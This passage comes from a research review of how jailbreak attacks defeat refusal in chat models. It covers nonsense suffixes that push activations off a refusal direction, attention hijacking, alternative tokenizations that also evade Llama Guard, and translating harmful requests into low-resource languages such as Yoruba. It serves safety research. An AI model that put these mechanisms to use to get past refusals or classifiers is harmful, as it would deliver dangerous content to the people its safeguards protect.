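| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by these measurements | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Qwen's coefficient of 3.05 for the push multiplies them by about 21, which would raise a combination's chance of success from 1% to about 18%. Adding the similarity of the requests to this regression raised the explained variance by less than 2 percentage points on every model.

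When the researchers tested each measurement separately, a request's alignment predicted success only on Vicuna. On Qwen and Llama 2, it became predictive once the regression also included the push. This is probably because refusal depends on the alignment that remains after adding the suffix, $c_i - p_{ij} = \mathbf{x}_{ij}\cdot\mathbf{r}$. After the same push, a request that started with a higher alignment has more left.

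By itself, the sideways shift predicted success on all four models, but in the joint regression its effect was smaller, and it was negative on two of them. Suffixes with a strong push may also tend to cause large sideways shifts. If so, most of the sideways shift's apparent effect came from the push.

These are correlations. The push is measured for a particular request and suffix just before the model answers, so a suffix that prevented refusal in some other way might also appear to have a strong push. But Arditi and colleagues had already shown that removing the refusal direction reduces refusals, so the push is plausibly part of the cause. On Llama 3.2, most of the variation must come from something else.

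Although these suffixes mean nothing to a reader, their success on new requests depends largely on a variable the model uses to refuse harmful requests on many topics. So an attack's strange appearance isn't evidence that it works through a quirk of spelling or tokens. Many different strings could have the same effect on one general variable, perhaps through accidental overlaps with other features.

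### The route from suffix to refusal

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced how jailbreak suffixes affect Gemma 2 2B. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the model's answer begins. Information can pass between tokens only through attention, so the researchers could block one route at a time. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the fixed tokens, almost all the previously successful attacks they tested failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes only occasionally stopped an attack.

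They also tested the route in the opposite direction by copying the attention outputs at the fixed tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. In most of the 300 pairs tested, the failed attack then succeeded. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed only the activations at those few tokens.

The suffixes seem to work by displacing the request's influence at the last fixed token. Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output there. The nonsense suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, while the request's contribution almost disappeared. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate the attention output more strongly.

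This would explain why the topic of the request hardly matters. If little information about the request reaches the final tokens, refusal can't depend much on what the request is. A suffix may also not need to change how the model represents harm when it reads the request, but only to keep that information from reaching the place where refusal begins. Later tokens in the answer can still attend to the request directly, which is presumably how the model answers it.

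### Lopsided transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen

Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2, even after they excluded requests that the target model answered without a suffix.

Transfer must depend on more than what two models have in common, or it would be about the same in both directions. The simplest explanation for the difference is that Qwen was the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes and Llama 3.2 the hardest. The search for suffixes may add to the difference. Suppose a small push is enough to stop Qwen from refusing, but Llama 3.2 requires a large one. A suffix that succeeds on Llama 3.2 must then give a large push, and will also work on Qwen if it has a similar effect there. A suffix that succeeds on Qwen may give only a small push, which would not be enough for Llama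 3.2.

The regression for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen resembled the one for Qwen's own suffixes, with a coefficient of 1.34 for the push. The regression for transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 showed no significant effects, but there were too few successes to learn much from this. The push predicted success for Llama 3.2's own suffixes, so the low transfer rate from Qwen doesn't show that Llama 3.2 lacks the mechanism.

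*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports a similar imbalance. Suffixes built on Llama 2 often worked on a Mistral model, but none built on the Mistral model worked on Llama 2. However, how hard a model is to attack directly doesn't fully predict how well suffixes built on it transfer. A DeepSeek model was harder to attack directly than Llama 2, but suffixes built on it transferred no better overall.

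All of these models are fairly small and old. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes built using Qwen3 4B to make AI agents follow instructions hidden in the material they read. The suffixes worked about a fifth to a third of the time on larger Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Regressions on small models may therefore be of little use for predicting which suffixes, if any, would work on stronger ones.

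### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

If many suffixes act on the same variable, other kinds of jailbreak might act on it too. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this on four chat models. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference between a model's activations with and without the jailbreak. They subtracted this average from the model's activations as it processed successful jailbreaks of the same type and of other types.

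Subtracting the difference computed from one type of jailbreak counteracted nearly all the other types. Depending on the model and the type, 0% to 14% of the previously successful jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same size. Differences computed from nonsense suffixes were among the most effective and left no successful jailbreaks on the three models where the researchers tested them. For most pairs of types, the differences had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they pointed partly in the same direction.

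This suggests a common mechanism but doesn't establish one. If each difference includes some movement away from refusal, subtracting it makes the model more likely to refuse, however the jailbreak works. The test with the random vector rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect, but not the possibility of a general increase in refusal.

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) also found a common pattern across seven attack methods and five models. Jailbreaks moved the activations for harmful requests toward those for safe ones, weakened the parts of the network that promote refusal, and strengthened the parts that promote agreement.

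More recent work has found differences by measuring harmfulness and refusal separately. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and the refusal direction from the tokens after it. They then compared successful attacks of three kinds on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Attack | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | Active | Suppressed |
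| Rewrites the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguises the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

So one attack can hide the harm, while another leaves it visible but prevents the refusal. The middle row counts against any account in which the refusal direction alone decides the answer, because the model complied even though that direction was active. Qwen 2.5 7B showed similar patterns. In a case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025), an expert also found that several template-based attacks shared one internal pathway while rewritten requests used another, but this was one person's analysis.

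These findings might be compatible, because the researchers looked at different layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions almost coincided in the middle layers and separated in later ones. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery measured differences in the middle layers of other models. If the two directions also coincide there, an attack that hides harm would look like one that suppresses refusal.

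Chua and colleagues also measured activations while the models wrote their answers. A strong harmfulness signal returned during the answer with the persona and rewriting attacks, and the signal was weaker with the code attack. An attack that hides this signal while the model reads the request hasn't necessarily removed the concept, and measurements at different tokens can lead to opposite conclusions about what the attack changed.

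### The same text in different tokens

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, normally splits a given text in one fixed way, even when its vocabulary allows others. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin". In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) used these alternative splits to change the tokens a model receives without changing any characters in the text.

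The first experiment tested whether models could still use the meaning of text split into tokens in nonstandard ways. Three models with 1, 2 and 7 billion parameters answered 15 multiple-choice questions under many random splits. Accuracy fell gradually as the splits became less like the standard one, so the models could still use much of the meaning.

Refusal was less reliable. The models generally complied least with harmful requests under the standard split and more under unusual ones. Llama 3's compliance rose and then fell as the splits became more unusual, as we would expect if the model first stopped refusing and then could no longer parse the request. When the researchers searched for effective splits instead of choosing them at random, average scores for harmful answers rose on all three models.

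Geh and colleagues attribute this to the difference in the amount of data used before and during safety training. Models learn from an enormous amount of text before safety training, and what they learn about a word seems to carry over to other ways of splitting it into tokens. Safety training uses much less data, nearly all of it split in the standard way, so refusal may not carry over as far. On this view, refusal depends partly on the form of a request, even when the model understands its content.

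Alternatively, refusing and answering might use the same representation of the request, but refusing might require a clearer signal. An unusual split could then weaken the representation enough to prevent refusal but not enough to prevent an answer. Aziz and colleagues measured the harmfulness direction for requests in different languages, and doing the same for each split would help to distinguish the two explanations.

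The unusual splits also transferred to Llama Guard, a classifier that checks whether requests are harmful and uses the same tokenizer as Llama 3. It missed about 3% of one set of harmful requests with the standard splits and 16% with splits found using Llama 3. An attack that changes only the encoding can therefore transfer between models that share a tokenizer, so this kind of transfer isn't evidence of a shared concept.

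### The same attack in a different place

Nonsense suffixes come right before the fixed tokens they need to influence, so their effect might depend on their position. Eddoubi and colleagues tested this on five chat models with about 7 billion parameters. They built some attacks for the end of a request and others for the start, then tried each attack in both places.

Neither position was better on every model. Counting an attack as successful if it worked in either position raised the success rate on the source model by 0 to 6 percentage points for attacks built for the end and 1 to 16 points for those built for the start.

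These increases don't show how often the moved attacks worked. On Mistral, for example, attacks built for the end succeeded 94% of the time there, and 94% of the time when success at either position counted. That second rate would be the same whether the moved attacks never worked or worked on exactly the same requests.

The figures for transfer between models are sometimes more informative. Attacks built for the end of a prompt on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna 24% of the time at the end and 73% of the time at either the start or the end, so at least 49% worked at the start. But a second attempt always gives another chance to succeed, so we would need to know how often Vicuna complies when random tokens come before the request.

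In successful attacks at the end, the later layers attended more to the adversarial tokens, but in successful attacks at the start, most layers attended more to the request. Crowding out the request may therefore be only one way for such an attack to work. The comparison with Ben-Tov and colleagues is loose, because Eddoubi and colleagues averaged attention weights from the answer and did not block any routes.

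An attack that depends on its position could still act on a general variable. Moving the attack might stop it from reaching the refusal mechanism without changing what it would do there. Testing this would require measuring how strongly the same tokens push the model away from refusal in each position. If the push disappeared whenever the attack failed, position would affect whether the attack reaches the mechanism, but not necessarily which variable it acts on.

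### Scrambled text that models can read

Some strings look like nonsense but work like ordinary instructions, which makes it harder than in the experiments so far to say whether a change affected a prompt's meaning or only its form. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe et al., 2023) collected Vicuna 7B's answers to 100 ordinary prompts and searched for other strings that made the same answers likely. It measured the difference between the answers to two prompts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if every possible answer is as likely after one prompt as after the other.

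For a request to describe how stars form, the search produced a jumble of word fragments with a divergence of 4.4 from the original. GPT-4, asked to guess the request from the answers, wrote a sensible question on the same subject with a divergence of 16.3. For the model, the jumble was therefore closer to the original than the readable question was.

Many of these strings also worked on other models. GPT-4 gave the highest of three ratings to 71% of the answers from Vicuna 7B itself, 75% of those from Gemini Pro and 62% of those from GPT-4. But the searches started from readable guesses by GPT-4, and some recognizable words remained in the strings. The strings might transfer because every model can read those words.

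Melamed and colleagues tested whether the strange tokens in the scrambled prompts affected the model's answers. Replacing a single token with a placeholder generally changed the answers more for scrambled prompts than for the originals, which shows that many of the strange tokens did matter. Scrambled prompts were less sensitive to word order than ordinary ones on Pythia models, but more sensitive on Mistral.

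In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examine 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia 6.9B in more detail. They tried deleting each token, then tried replacing each of those that remained with 10,000 common tokens. About 20% of the tokens could be deleted without changing the model's continuation. Some of the others had many unrelated substitutes, while others behaved like keywords and could be replaced only by a few tokens of similar meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was the hardest to replace, and it usually led into the continuation much as a word does in normal text. Replacements had some of the same effects in ordinary prompts, so the model probably processes these strings in much the same way as normal text.

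But the remaining keywords don't explain everything. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for scrambled texts that two models could translate back into the originals. They then asked five other models normal questions about these texts. As a control, they used the original words in random order with symbols inserted, which was also the starting point of the search.

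| Text given to the model | Correct answers about invented facts | Correct answers to simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Scrambled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words and symbols | 54% | 27% |

The search must have added information that helped models not used in the search. Some of this information is in patterns that models can learn. After training on scrambled arithmetic problems, models solved an average of 31.8% of new scrambled problems, compared with 20.6% after training on the normal versions and 11.9% after training with random tokens in place of the problems. This resembles the experiments in which classifiers learned from invisible changes to images, except that here the original words also matter. When Duan and colleagues excluded those words from the search, the results were much worse.

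The surrounding text also affects how a model reads scrambled text. As a model read the question that followed a scrambled text, its activations became more similar to those for the original, especially at words related to the content. The same string might therefore be readable as an instruction in some prompts but not others. If a scrambled attack fails on a new request, the new prompt may lack the context the model needed to read the attack.

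## Evidence from inside models that languages share concepts

When an attack works in two languages, separate evidence that the model has a concept shared between them makes it easier to conclude that the attack acts on that concept. Several groups have looked for such evidence without attacks, by recording or changing a model's activations while it translates words or recalls facts. Their results also suggest at which layers the model's representations of two languages become similar, and at which they differ again.

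### Copying a concept from one prompt to another

The most direct method is activation patching. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used it in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) on Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31. Each of their prompts gives five words with their translations, then a new word, and ends where the new word's translation should begin.

Suppose a source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and a target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The researchers ran the model on both prompts. At one layer $j$, they replaced the activations at the last token of the target prompt with those from the source prompt:

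$$\mathbf{h}^{(j)}_{\text{last}}(\text{target}) \;\leftarrow\; \mathbf{h}^{(j)}_{\text{last}}(\text{source})$$

The model then finished processing the target prompt. Its most likely answer depended on the layer they had chosen:

| Layer replaced | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | The Chinese word for "lemon" |
| 12–16 | "Limone", the Italian word for "lemon" |
| 17–31 | "Libro", the Italian word for "book" |

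Up to layer 11, the last token holds nothing specific to either translation, so the replacement makes no difference. From layer 12, its activations specify Italian as the output language but not the concept, which the model takes from the rest of the target prompt. From about layer 17, they specify both. At least in this task, the model therefore determines the output language before the concept. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, the middle stage was less distinct, which suggests that those models compute the language and the concept at overlapping depths.

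### Whether a concept is separate from its language

Two explanations fit these results. The model might have a single representation of BOOK, which it can express in any language. Or it might have only a German version, a French version and so on, with a separate translation procedure for each pair of languages.

In the simplest form of the first explanation, the activations for a word are the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language. Averaging them over $k$ languages then leaves the concept unchanged:

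$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\mathbf{z}_{\text{BOOK}}+\mathbf{z}_{\text{language } i}\big)=\mathbf{z}_{\text{BOOK}}+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{z}_{\text{language } i}$$

For example, if the German word gives the activations $(3, 1)$ and the Russian word gives $(3, -1)$, their average is $(3, 0)$, which keeps the 3 that stands for BOOK. If the second explanation is right, the activations might instead be $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 4)$, and their average, $(1, 2.5)$, might not represent anything in the model.

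To test this, Dumas and colleagues replaced the activations at the word to be translated, instead of at the end of the prompt, from layer $j$ through the last layer. With activations from a single source prompt, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" when the replacement began at any layer up to 15, so the concept had changed but the output language had not. Replacements that began later had little effect, presumably because the last token's activations already contained the necessary information from the word.

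They then used the average from several source prompts, with five input languages and five output languages. This made the right Chinese word more likely than a single source prompt did. Averaging over prompts with different examples but the same pair of languages brought no improvement, so the benefit came from combining languages. Averages also worked in six other models, and the models could write definitions of the averaged concepts.

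This result is strong evidence against the model having a completely separate version of each concept for each language. It doesn't prove that the representations of concept and language simply add together, because an average across languages can still be usable if the versions differ but lie close together. The concepts tested were also simple, mostly things one could draw. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no ready equivalent in many languages.

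### When the shared space appears in training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model learns each language separately and merges them later, or uses shared representations from early on. They repeated the averaging experiment on 26 copies of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for mainly European languages, saved at different points in its training. They used 398 nouns and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right. Earlier tests had checked only the first token, which can't always distinguish "organ" from "organizer".

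From early in training, the model produced the intended word from an averaged concept at least as often as when asked to translate the word normally, for most pairs of languages. Körner and colleagues also tried activations from a prompt that only copied an English word. At first, these worked best for answers in English, but for answers in Chinese or Russian, averages over other languages worked as well or better. So the shared space doesn't seem to begin as an English one that other languages join later.

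Languages differ in how well they connect to this space. Patching helped most when the output language was English, less when it was Chinese, and least when it was Russian, which had the smallest share of the training data of the three. The input language mattered less, since patching bypasses much of the model's processing of the input. But results for Swahili, which was not in the training data, fluctuated much more than the others. Patching also worked less well on rare words, and for French and Spanish input, it was less accurate than normal translation on the rarest ones.

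Native speakers then examined the answers and found that some of the apparent improvements were changes in behaviour. The French "avocat" can mean "attorney" or "avocado". The model sometimes translated it as "avocado", but patching in the averaged activations led it to answer "attorney", as in the data set. Most other languages have different words for the two, so averaging removes the ambiguity. Patching also stopped the model from copying the French word "tour" into English instead of giving the expected answer, "tower".

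This weakens one part of the argument by Dumas and colleagues. They attributed the improvement from averaging to a clearer signal of the concept, but some of it may come from selecting the sense that most languages share. The more important finding, that averages across languages are usable at all, doesn't depend on that explanation. Most of the wrong answers were related to the right one, such as "dress" for "skirt", so even a failed patch often carried part of the meaning.

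### Features that appear in several languages

Patching shows that activations can carry a concept between languages, but it doesn't identify the features involved. Circuit tracing tries to identify them by replacing parts of a model with a more readable approximation, in which only a few features are active at a time. Researchers then trace how those features affect one another.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a test of whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same concepts across languages. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and led to features for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude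 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. However, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artifacts, so it could have missed language-specific routes.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, measured how widely features are shared at each depth. They trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data. For each feature, they calculated the share $p_l$ of its activity that occurred in each language $l$, and then a score based on entropy:

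$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l\log p_l$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. A feature equally active in French and German and inactive in the other three scores $\log 2/\log 5$, about 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The pattern was the same whatever the share of English in the training data. It also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and in a model trained without any English, where sharing peaked at layers 5 and 6. This counts against the idea that models must translate everything into English internally, although a model trained mostly on English may still favour English. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* similarly reports that models gradually develop a small core of parameters that isn't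 tied to one language.

A high score doesn't by itself show that a feature represents a concept, since a feature for full stops would also be active in most languages. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also traced circuits for particular sentences, and found clusters of related words from several languages in the middle layers.

There were also exceptions. Circuits for determiners, such as "the" and "a", were largely specific to one language. A model with only four layers had about the same amount of sharing at every depth. Some features already linked translations at layer 0 when each word was a single token, but Arabic words were often split into small pieces, which the model put back together in its first layers, up to layer 3.

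Near the output, a small set of very active features helped determine the language of the answer. The researchers could change the language the model wrote in by suppressing the features for one language and activating those for another. These features partly drew on information about the language that was present from the early layers, so the middle layers preserve that information alongside shared concepts.

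### Correct answers lost on the way out

A model can get the concept right but still output the wrong word, because its last layers have to turn a shared concept into a word of a particular language. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Lost in Multilinguality*, using 2,619 facts, each written as a question in 17 languages. They tested Llama 2 7B on 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M, a smaller multilingual model, on seven.

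The researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to activations from an earlier layer to see which tokens those activations already make most likely. At each layer, they recorded how highly the correct answer ranked among all tokens, both in the language of the question and in English. In Llama 2, both versions of the answer rose sharply in rank from layer 12. At layer 28, the English version began to fall while the version in the question's language kept rising. In BLOOM, which has 24 layers, the answer began to rise at layer 15 and the two versions separated at layer 19.

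High similarity between activations in two languages could come from the questions' shared format alone. To check, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of questions about the same fact, about the same relation but different facts (such as the capitals of two countries), and about different relations. All three kinds of pair were similar at first. Pairs about different relations diverged at around layer 9, and pairs that shared only the relation diverged when the answer began to emerge. Only pairs about the same fact stayed similar until the change of language near the output, so in the middle layers the similarity depended on what the questions were about.

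When a model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, the right answer often still appeared in its middle layers. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 ranked the English word "Ottawa" highly in those layers but answered with the Chinese name for Toronto. In these cases, the model retrieved the correct fact but lost it while producing the answer.

The logit lens shows what a layer's activations would produce if the model stopped at that layer, which may differ from what the later layers use. A second experiment gives more direct support. The researchers replaced the end of each network with a linear map for each language, fitted only to questions the model already answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% on Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% on BLOOM. The maps can't have learned the answers the model had missed from their training examples,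 so they must have recovered information already in the activations.

But the map corrected only about a sixth of Llama 2's errors and a similar share of BLOOM's. In Llama 2, it began at layer 30, two layers after the change of language started, so some correct answers may have been lost before it could help. Others may never have been present in the model, so we can't attribute every failure in another language to the output stage.

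### Models that learned only one language

A multilingual model may have similar activations across languages because it learned those languages together. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning them together is necessary by comparing models that had each learned a single language. Most of these models belong to the Goldfish family, whose members have the same design but separate training data, vocabularies and weights. English made up at most 0.1% of the training text for the other main languages.

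The researchers gave two models translations of the same sentences and looked for the rotation (or reflection) $W$ that best converted one model's activations, $X$, into the other's, $Y$:

$$\min_{W}\;\lVert XW-Y\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad W^{\top}W=I$$

They then tested the rotation on about a thousand new sentences. After rotation, a sentence's closest match in the other model was its correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. Mappings that could also stretch the space reproduced the activations more accurately but found fewer correct translations. The two models therefore arranged sentences similarly relative to one another, but in different coordinates.

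The same rotation also transferred facts from an English model to a German one. While the German model read a sentence about one country's capital, the researchers replaced its activations at the country's name with rotated activations from the English model reading about a different country. They counted the replacement as a success if it made the German model more likely to predict the second country's capital.

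| Activations inserted into the German model | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own, for the second country | 98% |
| The English model's, rotated | 85% |
| Random, with similar statistics | About 50% |

Across five target languages, the rotated activations succeeded 66% to 85% of the time, compared with 76% to 98% for a model's own activations. These rates overstate the effect, because a random change succeeds half the time and the second capital only has to become more likely, not become the answer. For German, the rotated activations scored 35 percentage points above chance, which is 73% of the 48 points that the model's own activations gained. That is still a large share for a rotation fitted to whole sentences, at a different position in the text and for a different task.

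Without the rotation, the English activations did worse than chance, as we would expect if the two models use different coordinates. But *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* reports that, in models of the same family, activations inserted without any conversion pushed predictions in the right direction, most strongly in the early and intermediate layers. The experiments may differ in the layers they changed or how they measured success. Until someone explains the conflict, the result with the rotation is safer to rely on, because it comes with controls and agrees with the failure of soft prompts to transfer between unrelated models.

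These experiments also affect how we should interpret similarity between languages inside a multilingual model. If separately trained models arrange concepts alike, then one model could hold an English set of features and a Swahili set, arranged in the same way but in different directions. Measures that ignore rotation would count these as shared. But an attack that pushed activations along an English direction would not affect the Swahili one. Dumas and colleagues' patching rules this out for the concepts they tested, because the model could use activations copied from one language to another without any conversion. Patching is therefore better evidence than similarity for locating a shared feature.

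### What the layers predict for attacks

The experiments agree on a rough picture, in which a model's early layers depend on how a language is written, its middle layers are largely shared, and its last layers depend on the language of the answer. This leads to different predictions for attacks that act at different depths:

| Where the attack acts | Example | Expected result of translating the prompt |
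|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Unusual spelling or splitting into tokens | Usually fails, unless the new language is vulnerable to the same change |
| Middle layers | A story or persona that changes how the model interprets the request | Usually works, but less well in languages the model knows poorly |
| Last layers | Pressure to continue an answer in a particular form | Depends on the language of the answer more than that of the request |

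The boundaries depend on the model, the text and the position in the prompt. A badly tokenized Arabic request may reach the shared features several layers later than an English one. In Llama 2, a word's own token carried its meaning at much earlier layers than the last token did. We therefore can't tell what an attack acts on from the layer number alone.

Even an attack on the middle layers can lose part of its meaning when translated. A story that relies on a double meaning in English may keep only one of those meanings in Swahili, just as "avocat" kept only one of its meanings when researchers averaged it with other languages. These experiments also concern nouns, opposites and simple facts, whereas an attack usually has to change whether the model refuses. A model could share its concept of a weapon across languages and still have learned to refuse mainly in English, so researchers also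 test refusal directions in several languages.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku includes an attack that seems to act partly near the output. The attack hid a dangerous word in a puzzle, and the model began a harmful answer before detecting the problem. Features that promote correct grammar and consistency then helped keep the answer going, and the model refused only after finishing a sentence. If some of those features are specific to English, as the features for determiners seem to be in smaller models, the same attack could work differently in a language with a different sentence structure, even if the model handled the puzzle equally well.

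An attack can therefore fail in a new language at either end of the network. Suppose a story attack stops a model from refusing 60 of 100 requests in both English and Swahili. In English the model writes 60 harmful answers. In Swahili it loses the necessary facts while producing the words in 40 of those cases, so it writes only 20. Someone who counted harmful answers would conclude that the attack transfers poorly, although it had the same effect on refusal in both languages.

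Counting refusals separately would reveal this failure, but if the model still refused in Swahili, the attack might have stopped working either while the model read the request or while it began its answer. Researchers could try to distinguish these by keeping the request in Swahili and asking for the answer in English. If the attack then works, it must have survived the reading of the Swahili request, and the refusal in Swahili probably arose as the model began its answer. The test may not separate the two stages cleanly, because Llama 2 settled the output language halfway through the network when it translated words. Asking for English could therefore change the computation in some of the middle layers as well as the last ones.

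## Attacks and refusal directions carried between languages

To test whether a model refuses in the same way in every language, researchers have transferred three things between languages: the meaning of an attack, its exact characters, and a direction in the model's activations.

### What each operation holds fixed

| Operation | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Translating an attack | Its meaning, as far as the translation preserves it | Its tokens, script and word order |
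| Carrying over a literal string | The characters of the string | The language of the text around it |
| Applying a direction | The numbers that the experimenter removes from the activations or adds to them | The language of the prompt |

If an attack still works after translation, the model responds the same way to two texts with the same meaning, though this may be because it has a separate weakness in each language. If the same string works untranslated in both languages, the model may be responding to its tokens regardless of their meaning.

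Applying a refusal direction from one language to another is a more specific test. If a model had separate refusal directions for English and Thai, removing the English one would hardly affect refusals in Thai.

### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, ran this test in 14 languages. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate, then computed refusal directions as Arditi and colleagues had done in English. Their main measure was the compliance rate, the share of 572 harmful requests that a model didn't refuse.

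Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The researchers call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, so Yoruba did not qualify.

Removing the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in all the safety-aligned languages, on models from four families. On three models, removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai also raised compliance, to around 90% or more in the other safety-aligned languages. Adding a direction reduced compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B complied with none of the harmful requests in most languages. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel.

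This is strong evidence that these models have one refusal mechanism for many languages, because the researchers changed the activations directly and the effect didn't depend on a shared script or vocabulary.

### Why translation can still get past refusal

Translating a harmful request into Yoruba often prevents a refusal. This can happen even if both languages share a refusal direction, because harmful requests may not move the activations equally far along it in each language.

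Suppose a model refuses whenever its activations reach 5 along the refusal direction. Harmful requests average 8 in English but only 4 in Yoruba, and harmless ones average 1 in both. The model will refuse most harmful requests in English and few in Yoruba. Removing the direction would prevent refusals in both languages, and adding 5 along it would cause them in both. An experimenter would therefore find that the direction transfers perfectly, even though translating a harmful request into Yoruba is usually enough to avoid a refusal.

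Wang and colleagues found signs of this in the activations. Harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups in English but overlapped more in other languages, and harmful requests that the model answered lay between the groups. To measure the separation, they used the silhouette score. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance from the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance from those in the other group. The score is the average over all prompts of

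$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But it was 0.32 in Yoruba, where the model complied far more often than in German, so the score alone can't explain which languages are vulnerable. One reason may be that the score depends on distances in every dimension, while refusal depends mostly on one.

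An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers subtracted the average activations of refused harmful requests from those of answered ones. When they added this difference to the activations of refused requests, the model answered 20% to 70% of them. When they subtracted it from those of answered requests, the model refused nearly all of them. A request's position between the two groups therefore affects whether the model refuses it, though this doesn't explain why translations end up there.

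Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested whether the model fails to detect the harm or detects it without refusing. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar structure and length, translated the pairs into 17 languages, and fitted a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) in each language. On three models, the probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests well in all but the languages with the least training data. They worked well even in languages such as Swahili, in which the models rarely refused. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes did little better than guessing in the late layers.

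There seem to be two kinds of failure. In Swahili, information about harm is present but doesn't trigger a refusal, which agrees with what Aziz and colleagues found. In Yoruba and Zulu, much of that information may be missing. A probe can succeed even where the silhouette score is low, because it needs only one direction along which the groups differ, but it may also detect information the model never uses.

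The probes for different languages pointed in quite different directions. The smallest angle between the English and non-English sets of harmfulness directions was 40 to 65 degrees for widely used languages and nearly 90 degrees for the least-resourced ones. These angles are weak evidence that models represent harm differently in each language, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, two probes fitted to a few hundred prompts each can point in very different directions and still separate the same groups.

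### Recognizing harm and refusing

The refusal direction appears to belong to a late stage, after the model has judged the request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the prompt, which ends with fixed tokens that follow the request. At the end of the request, harmful instructions that the model went on to accept had activations similar to those of other harmful instructions. At the end of the prompt, their activations resembled those of harmless instructions that the model accepted. Activations at the earlier position therefore reflected whether the instruction was harmful, and those at the later position reflected whether the model would accept it.

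To test whether these differences affected the model's judgement, the researchers followed each harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer with a word of agreement or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to agreement. A push along the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, but it generally left the answer at "No", so a model can refuse a request without judging it harmful.

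This limits what the transfer of a refusal direction shows. If a direction from Chinese removes refusals in Thai, both languages use the same final mechanism. But the model might still recognize harm separately in each language, because disabling that mechanism would stop refusals however the harm was recognized. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns a stage after the model recognizes harm.

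A better test of whether the model shares a concept of harm between languages would be to compute the harmfulness direction in Chinese, add it to the activations for harmless Thai requests, and ask the model in Thai whether those requests could cause harm.

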